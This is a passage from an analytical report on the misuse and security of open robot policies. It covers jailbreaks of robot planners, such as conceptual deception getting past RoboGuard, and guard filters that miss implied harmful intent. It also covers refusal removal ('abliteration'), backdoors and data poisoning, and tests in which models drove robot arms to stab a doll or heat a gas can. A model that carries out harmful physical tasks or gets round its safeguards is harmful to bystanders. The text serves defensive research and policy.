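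*When the World Is the Test Suite* reports results on this set for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a recent closed Google model for reasoning about robot tasks. RoboPAIR succeeded 81.1% of the time without a guard and 31.1% with RoboGuard. Conceptual deception still succeeded 94.4% of the time with RoboGuard.

Both results are much worse than those in RoboGuard's own tests. The benchmark includes harms such as discrimination and theft, which the guard's original rules on privacy, injury and hazardous areas might not cover. It also starts from single images, while RoboGuard was designed for a robot that keeps updating a map. The high rate for conceptual deception is surprising, since RoboGuard checks the plan and is not given the deceptive wording. Its constraints may not have covered the harm in the planned steps, or translating the plan into logic may have removed the details that made it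 harmful.

Yeke and colleagues summarise a defence by its average over a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{SR}=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{ASR}(A)$$

Averaging over RoboPAIR and conceptual deception alone would give RoboGuard a security rate of 37%. An attacker who can choose between them would use conceptual deception and succeed 94% of the time, so the worst case is more informative than the average.

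These results show that robot planners remained vulnerable in 2026, and that a jailbreak can work on a model whose weights only its developer has. They don't establish a trend over time. GPT-4o resisted Zhang and colleagues' attacks better than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the newer Gemini model was tested with different requests and scored by a different method.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes ROSClaw, a system that checks each action against preset limits before the robot carries it out. Some models used as planners proposed actions outside those limits up to 4.8 times as often as others.

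### Whether VLAs refuse after action training

Many VLAs start from a vision-language model that has learned a lot about what is dangerous. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge affects what the robot does, using a benchmark called *HazardArena*. It pairs safe and unsafe tasks that need nearly the same movements. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or a stove.

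The researchers trained four VLAs only on the safe tasks. As the models got better at these, they also got better at the unsafe ones. In simulation, π0 ended up completing 36% of safe tasks and 33% of unsafe ones.

Even the small difference may not reflect caution. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the robot reached a point just before the harm became irreversible, and π0 did so in 61% of unsafe runs. It often carried out most of the dangerous task and then failed at the end. A low rate of completed harm is therefore weak evidence of refusal when the robot is clumsy.

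They then trained the policies to refuse unsafe instructions, using demonstrations in which the arm approached the workspace and returned to rest without completing the task. They mixed these in equal parts with safe demonstrations. They tested π0 on a physical Franka arm, with 100 trials per condition, and used harmless substitutes for the dangerous elements, such as a soft mannequin for the baby.

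| π0 on the physical arm | Safe version completed, before → after refusal training | Unsafe version completed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% → 83% | 82% → 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% → 33% | 25% → 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% → 55% | 33% → 0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% → 31% | 17% → 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% → 35% | 41% → 0% |

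A VLA can therefore learn to refuse with little loss of normal performance, at least on these tasks. Chen and colleagues warn that the policies may have learned to recognise particular words or objects. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that look alike, including handing things to a baby. That task had no failures on the physical arm. The tests don't show whether the policy would refuse a new kind of danger or resist an attacker trying to bypass its refusal.

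The researchers needed open weights for this experiment because they had to retrain the models, but they needed only an instruction to make π0 carry out the unsafe tasks.

### Filters that read the instruction

Most VLAs can't refuse harmful requests, so a developer might add a filter that checks requests first. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested three language models designed to flag harmful chatbot requests. The tests used five simulated kitchen tasks and changed only the reason the user gave for each. In one example, the task was to put cream cheese in a bowl, and the reason was to make a dog sick. The reason implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it bluntly.

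| | Harmless reason | Harm implied | Harm stated | Harm announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 completes the task | 97.1% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 95.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 flags it | 0% | 6% | 33% | 92% |
| WildGuard flags it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard flags it | 0% | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| Human annotators call it harmful | 10% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

π0.5 ignored the purpose completely. The filters caught most blunt requests but almost none of the implied ones, even though people usually recognised the intent. Adjusting the filters to robot instructions helped only at a high price. To let through fewer than half of the implied-harm runs, most filters had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions.

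OpenVLA-OFT completed none of the 560 runs that included a reason. It also failed when the reason was harmless, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. Its results therefore look much safer but don't show whether it can refuse.

A filter that checks the camera image as well as the instruction can catch some dangers that aren't clear from the instruction alone. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge each task from both. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their test but none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet. It also wrongly flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

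Neither kind of filter can detect a purpose that the user keeps secret and the scene doesn't reveal. Someone who wants to burn a person can ask the robot to turn on the stove. The in-context attacks on the Go2 and the Jackal worked similarly, by removing much of what made the request sound harmful.

Karne and Balaji also looked for signs of harmful intent inside the VLAs, which requires access to the weights. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal states and measured the chance that it would score a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one. When the harm was implied, this chance was 20 percentage points lower for π0.5 than for PaliGemma, and 27 points lower for OpenVLA-OFT than for Prismatic. When the harm was stated outright, it was only 3 and 14 points lower, respectively.

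Robot training seems to make implied harm harder to detect, but the models may still encode the information in a form that a simple probe can't detect. The base models' near-perfect scores may partly reflect vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words did almost as well. Both VLAs had been further trained on LIBERO, so the experiment can't separate the effect of general robot training from the effect of learning a few kitchen tasks. When used as an alarm, the π0.5 probe flagged only 12% to 16% of harmful instructions.

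## Whether open robot policies can be misused differently from open text models

Adversarial patches, backdoors and poisoned data make a robot act against its owner's wishes, but sometimes the owner intends harm. Someone could buy a robot arm, download a capable policy and use them to injure another person without attacking any model.

The risk of someone attacking a robot policy should be judged separately from the risk of its owner misusing it. A policy that is easy to attack endangers the people around it even if it is mediocre, but a malicious owner gains little from a policy that can't do its job.

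### Marginal risk for a robot policy

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. With $H$ for the harm that occurs over some period, this is

$$\Delta R = \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{no release}]$$

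The second term is easy to underestimate. If a developer keeps a new arm policy secret, a malicious owner can still download an older one, connect the arm to a commercial language model, steer it by remote control, or injure someone by hand. An owner who has the arm tip a hot pot over somebody causes serious harm, but the release adds nothing to $\Delta R$ if they would otherwise have tipped the pot themselves.

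Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate and that small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, though no single release looks important. *OnlyAct* (2026), which presents an action encoder and a video world model, makes a marginal-risk argument for having no special safeguards. It describes the misuse risk as comparable to that of AdaWorld, the model it builds on. That may well be true, but if every developer compares a release only with the previous one, nobody tracks the total increase in risk.

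### Point by point against text models

A text model mainly gives its user information, which might include how to make an explosive. A robot policy supplies physical skills, but hardly anyone needs a policy to pick up a knife, so its main use to an attacker is as labour. A robot can act while its owner is elsewhere, carry on for hours, or work where the owner would be in danger.

An open policy can also carry out the movements for a language model that plans well but moves badly. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic had general language models control a simulated Franka arm in kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO. When the models commanded the gripper themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when they could supervise a pretrained VLA. The combination still did worse overall than the VLA alone, but the strongest models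 helped with tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself. A malicious owner might therefore be able to do more with an open policy by pairing it with a language model.

Misusing an open robot policy requires more expensive hardware than misusing an open text model. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an AI security executive said that a laptop costing about $400 is enough to strip a text model of its refusals and run it. Using a robot policy also requires a robot that suits it. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, intends its base MolmoAct2 checkpoint for further fine-tuning on the target robot, and warns that behaviour may vary between robots and environments. However, Ai2's *MolmoAct 2 shows what open models can unlock for robotics* (2026) describes a software engineer who got the model working on his own robot during a hackathon weekend, on jobs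 it hadn't specifically trained for. The article is promotional and describes a hackathon winner, so it shows that quick adaptation is possible but not that it is typical.

A central worry about open text models is that people can remove their refusals. "Abliteration", which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing, now takes as little as a few minutes with an automated tool. According to WXXI News, Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Most VLAs have no refusals to remove, so publishing their weights doesn't expose a safeguard of this kind.

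Some developers put a safeguard in the prompt instead. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) tests an instruction, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that tells a vision-language model to return no valid motion plan if the movement might injure someone. An owner who writes the prompt can leave that instruction out.

Text models are much easier to misuse at scale than robot policies. One person can run many copies of a text model on rented computers and send messages to thousands of people, but every working copy of a robot policy needs a robot. The arms in one recent test list at $2,999 each, so a hundred would cost about $300,000, and the owner would still have to get each one near a victim.

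Neither open robot policies nor open text models send usage data to their developers. A closed provider can watch for misuse, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused its models. Robots do leave physical evidence, such as a purchase record and the machine itself. Someone who misused a robot arm on their kitchen table would struggle to hide their responsibility, but hiding it is much easier with a machine that can travel.

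A robot policy is most clearly worse than a text model in how directly it can cause harm. The policy's output moves the robot, while a person usually has to act on what a text model writes, unless the model is itself carrying out a cyberattack. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that embodied systems can more easily cause immediate physical damage than purely virtual ones, though they accept that many of the risks are extensions of those from virtual AI. Direct harm also isn't necessarily large, since a single robot arm can reach only a few people, while a text model that helped someone make a biological weapon could endanger many.

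### The argument that open robotics is a security risk

Righetti, a roboticist, and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, make the case that open robotics deserves a debate of its own. Their argument, which Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, set out for other roboticists, rests on three premises:

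1. Open publications, software and hardware lower the barriers to building robots for military or harmful purposes.
2. Open models increasingly work across different robot bodies and sensors. They are becoming "misuse-ready", because misusing them takes less engineering.
3. Robotics has no specific regulation and little guidance on what to publish, unlike nuclear and biological research.

They conclude that roboticists should develop their own guidance and assess risks before publishing. They don't want the field to close, and think closing it indiscriminately would be very damaging.

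#### Lower barriers

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from drones. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers now widely use Betaflight, open software for controlling multi-rotor aircraft, in kamikaze drones. For almost a decade, armed groups such as the Islamic State have combined commercial drones with open software to carry out attacks and get around no-fly zones. For ground robots, the civilian software ROS has a military offshoot called ROS-M.

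These examples show that people adapt civilian robot software for weapons, often without its developers' involvement, but not how much openness contributed. Righetti and Boulanin call the falling price of commercial drones "certainly the main enabling factor" in Ukraine, and they note that military use isn't necessarily misuse. Estimating the marginal risk requires knowing what these groups would have done without the open software. The Islamic State could already buy ready-to-fly drones, so some of its attacks would probably have happened anyway.

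They also argue that robotics differs from nuclear and biological research because any motivated person can already build a mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary commercial parts. If so, the total risk from robotics is large, but the next release adds less to it. This partly weakens their case, because it is better evidence that the field has a problem than that releasing a particular robot policy would make the problem worse.

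#### Misuse-ready models

Righetti and Boulanin give no example of anyone misusing a generalist policy, so the second premise is a forecast, though a plausible one. A policy that needs weeks of data collection for each new robot is of little use to someone with no robotics training, but Ai2's hackathon story suggests that a skilled user can cut this work to a weekend.

A policy can be easy to install and still bad at the task. Righetti and Boulanin say risk depends partly on how mature the work is, how much expertise it takes to reuse, who would be harmed and how widely. They consider drone flight software riskier than an open-source surgical robot because people are more likely to misuse it directly and a drone's mobility allows harm on a larger scale. A table-top policy would presumably be much closer in risk to the surgical robot.

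#### Little guidance

Developers' answers to a common checklist for machine-learning papers give the third premise some support. The checklist asks whether researchers have safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. *NS-VLA* (2026) answers "N/A" on the grounds that a manipulation policy is not a generative model, a scraped dataset or anything else with a high risk of misuse. *ALAM* (2026) gives a similar answer. Both may be right about their own models, but neither explains what a person could do with the policy and a robot.

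*RoboAlign-R1* (2026) comes closer to a risk assessment. It says that its world model and reward model were trained only on single-arm table-top work, and that the project will reconsider restricted access and safety filters if it expands to more kinds of robot or open-domain video. But most of its answer concerns images, including the point that the model cannot generate human faces.

These papers are too few to represent the whole field. They show that some roboticists are asked about misuse, which slightly weakens the claim that roboticists have no reason to think about it. But the question was written with text and image models in mind. The lack of guidance for robot policies makes people less likely to notice when a policy becomes dangerous, though it doesn't make the policy itself more dangerous.

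### Whether drones are a guide to robot arms

Flight software is useful to an attacker because the drone it controls can carry an explosive across a border or a fence while its operator stays far away. The software only has to keep the aircraft stable and get it roughly to the right place, since the explosive does the damage.

A table-top arm running a manipulation policy has little in common with a drone. The arm can't leave the table, so the victim has to come within reach and stay there. Harm also depends on delicate steps, such as grasping a knife by the handle, any of which may fail. The drone precedent is therefore weak evidence about how much an arm policy adds to the risk of misuse.

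The comparison with Betaflight holds in one respect. Betaflight's developers didn't have to intend military use for their work to end up in weapons, and the same could happen to a policy that moves a robot through a building. The comparison would be much closer for a policy that controls a mobile robot with hands, or one that finds and follows people using camera images.

### Reasons to doubt a separate concern

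The simplest objection is that today's open policies aren't good enough to be useful weapons. In September 2026 the company Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test that gave a pair of robot arms five dangerous instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a can of compressed air on a burner. In *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Tom's Hardware reports the results for one open policy and two closed language models, with 100 trials each.

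| Model | Weights | Safety refusals | Tasks attempted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | Open | 0 | 71 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 2 | 97 | 60 |

MolmoAct2, the open policy, never refused but was still the least dangerous of the three. It had completed none of 100 trials in Robocurve's earlier test of harmless stationery tasks, so its failures come from lack of skill. If Robocurve used the MolmoAct2 checkpoint that Ai2 publishes for two-armed robots of this make, an unfamiliar body is a less likely explanation. Overheating arms ended 25 of the 300 trials, but excluding the affected attempts raises MolmoAct2's completion rate only from 8.5% to 10.2%.

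Astra's 60 completions also seem surprising compared with the 5.5% that Berman and colleagues measured in July for the best model without a VLA. Berman and colleagues tested earlier models on different tasks, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress directly. Still, general language models may be turning into usable robot policies on their own, which would make an open VLA less important to a malicious owner.

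#### Refusals on closed models

Closed models can refuse harmful requests, but they rarely do so when controlling a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven closed models the RoboHarm tasks, first as text questions and then through a simulated robot. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 19% of the simulated trials, in which they saw camera images and commanded the gripper. Six of them also controlled a physical robot this way and refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of the physical trials.

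Part of the reason is that the models didn't recognise the danger. In the 174 trials where models agreed to put the compressed-air can on the burner, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models warn about these in text. An owner who wants to cause an explosion has no reason to mention the danger.

For now, keeping weights secret prevents little of this kind of misuse, so a weak open policy adds little risk. It could add more if closed models gain better safeguards, even if the open policy itself stays the same. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) describes a check that shows Astra the camera images before the robot moves and asks whether it would carry out the instruction. Without the check, Astra refused in none of 15 hazardous trials and completed the harm in four. The check would have stopped all 15, and it flagged none of the harmless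 controls.

An owner who runs the control software can delete such a check, but a provider could enforce something like it on its own server. If closed providers did this, malicious owners would have more reason to use open policies, and the marginal risk of releasing a good open policy would rise.

#### Cheaper means and outside testing

A person with a knife or a kettle could also do most of the harm that a robot arm could. An owner who wants to act from a distance can control the arm remotely, without a policy. A human operator will usually handle an arm better than MolmoAct2 does and can adapt when the victim moves. The policy becomes useful only when the owner can't attend to the robot, has lost contact with it, or wants to run several at once.

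Openness also has benefits that count against closing models. In a July 2026 letter quoted by CBS News, more than 70 companies argued that open models let people discover and fix vulnerabilities. The companies had an interest in the outcome, but most of the research on adversarial patches and backdoors in VLAs supports their point, because that research needed access to the weights. Bengio and colleagues agree that open release lets more people find flaws, but add that it doesn't guarantee anyone will.

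This benefit mostly concerns attacks by third parties, though. Finding an adversarial patch that blinds an arm helps the owner protect it, but doesn't stop an owner from misusing the arm. For deliberate misuse, outside testing is mainly useful for showing what a policy can do, as RoboHarm did for MolmoAct2. Testers can also do this with closed models through ordinary access.

### An arm, a robot dog and a drone

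Both sides of the argument look different once the policy has a particular body.

For a **table-top arm**, the opposing case is stronger, because the owner could nearly always do the same harm more reliably by hand. The most likely exception is harm to somebody who depends on the robot and can't easily move away. Lindahl (2025) reports on research in which language models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane from its user. An abusive carer could also do this in person, but a robot would let them do it every day from another room. The arm would have to be near the person's bed or chair, and a remote-controlled one could already do much the same, so an open policy adds only a little.

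A legged robot can go and find its victim. Berman and colleagues note that gait policies, which turn commands such as "forward" or "turn left" into leg movements, are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots. They had language models steer a simulated robot dog using one of these policies and a camera. The best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven tasks, including searching an arena and getting through a maze. The models had trouble remembering where things were and working out their own position.

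Surveillance is probably the most plausible misuse. Perlo and colleagues note that a robot's mobility and sensors let it collect data that a fixed camera or microphone can't. A robot dog that follows someone through a building needs to walk and recognise its target, which is easier than handling objects. Another open VLA for manipulation would add little to this risk, because the language model does the navigation and the gait policy is already public. A reliable open navigation policy that ran on the robot itself would add more, because the owner would need neither a human driver nor a provider that might notice the misuse.

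Righetti and Boulanin name vision-based navigation, autonomous targeting and swarming as drone capabilities that open work could improve. Their worry is well founded, but it has little to do with the VLAs in this literature. A policy trained to put carrots in pots can't fly an aircraft, and software that can is already open, so the marginal risk of releasing such a policy to a drone owner is close to zero. A policy that could fly a cheap drone to a chosen person using only its camera would add serious risk even if it missed half the time, because the operator could launch several drones and they would keep working if the radio link were jammed.

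Concern about misuse therefore depends much more on how mobile the robot is and whether it needs an operator than on whether it runs a VLA, so no single judgment covers all open robot policies.

### Documented misuse and the capability to watch for

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an owner using an open VLA to hurt someone, and the robots that stabbed dolls did so in tests. Righetti and Boulanin's examples involve flight software, robot middleware and Meta's Llama text models, which the US and Chinese militaries reportedly use.

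That is weak evidence of safety. Nobody seems to keep a systematic record, and Righetti and Boulanin recommend that the field start one. Known cases are also likely to come more often from closed models. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, finds that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. Criminals may prefer them because they are more capable, but closed providers can also see misuse and report it, while the developer of an open model can't see what a criminal does with it on their own computer.

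Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that open-weight models had not led to widespread catastrophic misuse, and warn against treating this as evidence of safety. Robot policies call for further caution because today's open VLAs would be poor tools for a malicious owner, so we should expect few cases of misuse however many people would like to misuse them. A lack of cases would be more reassuring a few years after good policies had become common.

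The judgement would change if a cheap mobile robot could reliably complete tasks with many steps in unfamiliar places without an operator. In a task with ten independent stages and no retries, a robot that succeeds at each stage 90% of the time finishes about 35% of attempts, and one that succeeds 99% of the time finishes about 90%. One person could then send out several robots and expect most of them to complete the task, which neither remote control nor doing the task by hand allows.

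A developer could test for this before release by running the policy on a robot and in a building that weren't in its training data, and recording how often it completes harmless tasks that need the same skills. For flying robots, a much lower success rate should cause concern, because reaching a person may be the only step that has to succeed.

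## Safeguards, disclosure and law for open releases

A developer can keep a policy private if they think it is too dangerous to release. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, monitor their use or force anyone to update. Righetti and Boulanin list several ways to release robotics work that fall between fully open and fully closed. The value of each for a robot policy depends on how much of its protection remains after someone copies and fine-tunes the weights.

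### Which controls survive copying

In a staged release, the developer opens the model to larger and larger groups and looks for misuse at each step. For a robot policy, this could mean running it on the developer's own server, then giving the weights to a few laboratories, then publishing them. After the last step, the developer can no longer monitor use, but it still has what it learned and the fixes it made in the earlier steps.

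Controlled access means giving the model only to people who identify themselves and accept conditions. It works until somebody passes on the file. If each of $n$ recipients leaks it with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the chance is about 1% for a dozen laboratories but 63% for a thousand users.

Leaving skills out of a released policy works better as a safeguard after the file is copied, because nobody can extract a skill that the file doesn't contain. A developer might publish a table-top policy but withhold a version that steers a mobile robot through buildings. Someone could still train the missing skill, but would need suitable recordings and a robot to test it on.

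Technical safeguards include geofencing, monitoring and protection against tampering. An owner can delete any safeguard that runs as ordinary software beside the policy. Limits on force and speed in the motor controller apply whichever weights the owner installs, which is an advantage robots have over text models. These limits don't help with arms that people build themselves from open designs.

A licence still applies to every copy, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence prohibited it. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that developers could respond to a breach by revoking access, refusing updates or suing. Refusing updates may hurt the owner of a commercial robot that needs support, but not someone who already has a complete copy of the weights.

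### Frameworks written for language models

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to general-purpose models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Under it, developers can publish the weights of green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. Z.AI staged the release of its own GLM-5.3, and outside security partners tested the model before the company published the weights.

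Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced person could make it do after fine-tuning, and setting the danger threshold lower than for a closed model. The advice about fine-tuning suits robot policies because many base checkpoints do little on a new robot until someone fine-tunes them. A developer who tested only the base checkpoint could badly underestimate what users could do with it.

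Other parts of the framework are harder to apply to robots. Tse and colleagues regard filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences for open weights, but it would probably achieve much less for a robot policy. A language model can't easily produce instructions for making a pathogen that its training data never mentioned. The policies that Chen and colleagues trained only on safe tasks, however, also learned the unsafe versions, which need nearly the same movements.

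Chen and colleagues also taught policies to refuse, but they didn't test whether the refusals survive further training. Tse and colleagues cite evidence from language models that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Because most people who download a VLA fine-tune it, many might remove its refusals without meaning to.

The framework's red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but not injuries caused by robots. Righetti and Boulanin propose that roboticists agree on their own risk levels. As a starting point, they give a matrix that scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. An unlikely but severe misuse scores 3, which the matrix labels "medium" but the key below it labels "low", a level that may need no action. Releasing a capable robot policy could plausibly lead to rare but serious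 harm, so a developer would need to resolve this inconsistency before using the matrix.

### What developers state in model cards and licences

The OpenVLA model card lists the weights under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use and disclaims all warranties. Its "out-of-scope" paragraph states that the model won't work on unfamiliar robots without fine-tuning. The card does not mention misuse or security testing.

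NVIDIA's documents for its GR00T models go further, mainly in assigning responsibility. The safety card for GR00T N1.6, *Safety & Security*, warns that NVIDIA neither tested nor intended the model for critical applications that require functional safety, where people's safety depends on the control system working correctly. Anyone who uses the model for these applications does so at their own risk and must add the necessary guardrails. The card doesn't mention adversarial testing.

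NVIDIA (2026) advertised the next version, GR00T N1.7, as "factory-floor ready", explaining that its commercial licence allows production use. The company calls *GR00T-H-N1.7*, a variant for surgical robots, "ready for commercial use" and leaves legal compliance to the user. Both phrases describe what the licence permits, but a buyer could easily mistake them for evidence of safety. For another variant, *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, NVIDIA asks developers to address "unforeseen product misuse" and provides a link for reporting security vulnerabilities.

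Under the October 2025 version of the NVIDIA Open Model License, users who disable a guardrail without putting in a similar one automatically lose their rights to the model. This gives NVIDIA a legal argument against someone who removes a language model's refusals, but it has little effect on a robot policy that has no guardrails. The licence also provides the model "as is" and requires users to cover NVIDIA's costs if a third party makes a claim over their use of it. These terms settle who pays between NVIDIA and the user, but they don't determine what an injured bystander can claim.

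It can be hard to tell which licence applies to a model. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, Hugging Face user hrayo712 pointed out that GitHub listed GR00T N1.7 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while its model card named NVIDIA's own licence. NVIDIA (2026) has since published another agreement for its open models, so users need to check the terms of the exact checkpoint they download.

The most specific safety advice comes from a smaller release, a community fine-tune for two-armed robots. Its card, *GR00T N1.7*, rules out unattended operation. It also rules out use near people without a hardware emergency stop and enforced limits on workspace and torque. This caution is appropriate because the developers report no success rates from simulation or physical robots.

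*Lift, See, Act* (Ge, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to pretrain robot policies on videos of people. Like *NS-VLA*, it answers "N/A" to the checklist question about safeguards. It explains that the work releases no high-risk generative models, scraped datasets or deployed robots that directly enable misuse, and adds that any real deployment should take place "under controlled safety constraints". The explanation is reasonable, because a training method is several steps away from a working robot. But the paper leaves the constraints to whoever deploys the policy, without saying what they should be.

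Righetti and Boulanin want to change these habits. Their roadmap has four parts:

- teaching students about misuse within ordinary robotics courses;
- rewarding risk assessment, for example with prizes or as a condition of funding;
- screening high-risk papers and restricting access to some code and data;
- agreeing on uses that the field won't support.

Prizes and courses need little coordination. Screening is more contentious, and Righetti and Boulanin accept that it needs clear rules so that laboratories, companies and governments can't use it as an excuse for secrecy. Screening would also have to happen before publication, because restricting a repository later doesn't affect copies people already have.

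### What a signature proves

A user who downloads a policy needs to know whether the file is the one its developer published. The simplest check is to compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole file, with the hash the developer published. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. The developer can also sign the hash with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

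Signature checks would catch someone who altered OpenVLA's weights and passed them off as the original. They wouldn't catch a backdoor that the developer had put there, because an attacker who trains a bad checkpoint can sign it as their own. A company that unknowingly trained on poisoned demonstrations would also produce a valid signature for a poisoned policy.

Righetti and Boulanin mention the attempt to hide a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program distributed with Linux. The person responsible had spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer, so the backdoored versions came from someone authorized to publish releases.

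The signature also has to cover more than the weights. OpenVLA's example code lets the downloaded repository run its own code on the user's computer. A malicious repository could therefore attack the computer before the robot moved.

Dataset hashes identify exactly which recordings a developer used. With contributor records as well, the developer can work out which checkpoints a poisoned episode or an untrustworthy contributor has affected. However, a published list of hashes doesn't prove that the developer trained on those files and nothing else. Checking this would mean repeating the whole training run, and small numerical differences would probably still produce slightly different weights.

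Fine-tuning changes a file's hash, so a warning that lists a bad checkpoint's hash won't identify the policies that users derived from it. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring which base model a variant came from, and watermarks that can remain in modified weights. Someone determined to hide a model's origin can defeat both techniques, but the techniques could still help to find and warn users who have no reason to disguise their models.

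### Whom to tell about an attack

Security researchers commonly tell a vendor about a flaw privately and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. Wojcik (2024) reports in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* that the University of Pennsylvania team behind RoboPAIR told the affected companies about its robot jailbreaks before releasing the study and worked with them afterwards. Those companies could act on the warning because a provider can update a language model on its own server for every customer at once.

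Bühler and Schutera published their code, evaluation scripts and poisoned-episode generator for SmolVLA, with links to the datasets. They don't mention warning Hugging Face. There is a good case for publishing, because their attack exploits ordinary training rather than a bug that someone could quietly fix, and it is simple enough to rebuild from the paper's description. Developers of dataset filters also need poisoned examples to test against.

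Still, a private warning would have taken little effort and given Hugging Face time to check existing uploads. Following Righetti and Boulanin's advice to remove problematic details before publishing, researchers could compromise by publishing the results and some labelled examples at once and releasing the generator later. The labels matter because developers collect community datasets in bulk and could accidentally train on a poisoned research dataset.

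A warning also helps only if the vendor responds. In September 2025, researchers published an exploit that could take over fleets of Unitree robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Unitree then announced it had finished most of the fixes. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, said Unitree had ignored earlier reports.

### What a vendor can fix

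Developers can usually fix a flaw in a robot's ordinary software by correcting the code and sending out an update, but the remedy for a flaw in public weights depends on the attack.

If a released checkpoint contains a backdoor, the developer can withdraw it, publish its hash as a warning and release a clean replacement. Anyone who has fine-tuned the backdoored checkpoint needs to start again from the clean one, because the backdoor may have survived fine-tuning. If the training data was poisoned, the developer has to remove the poisoned episodes and retrain.

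Adversarial patches are harder to deal with. A developer can train the policy to resist known patches and publish the new weights, but an attacker can download those too and compute a new patch. The old weights also stay in use until users replace them. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products share a few base models, one unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them.

The robot's manufacturer often has better options than the policy's developer. It can update the controller's limits, add a monitor or correct misspelt instructions before they reach the policy. These fixes leave the weights unchanged, and the manufacturer can usually send them directly to its own robots.

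### European law

Three EU laws are particularly relevant to robots with learned policies. They place most of the duties on whoever sells the finished robot.

| Law | When it applies | Free and open-source suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | No general exemption, but its duties concern people who sell machinery or safety components |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Outside the law if they don't supply the software commercially; lighter duties for organisations that support open projects |
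| AI Act | General-purpose models since 2 August 2025; high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or, within regulated products, 2 August 2028 | Partly exempt, but not for high-risk systems |

The dates for the high-risk rules are later than in the original AI Act (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

#### Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. A policy that puts carrots in a pot probably falls outside this rule if a separate controller keeps people safe. A policy whose weights no longer change may not count as self-evolving.

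The manufacturer still has to make the control system withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. With so many attacks published, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that an adversarial patch was unforeseeable. A company that installs a new policy on a robot it bought may take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard that calls for extra protection.

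#### Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, including most robots, but not medical devices such as surgical robots. A manufacturer that builds an open policy into its product must check the policy with due care. It must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in the product, though a laboratory demonstration wouldn't trigger this duty.

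The law probably doesn't cover a university that publishes a policy without commercial aims. Hosting a file on a public repository doesn't by itself count as selling it. NVIDIA is a harder case, because it gives its policies away but sells the computers that run them. It is also unclear whether weights count as open-source software when the developer keeps the training data private.

#### AI Act

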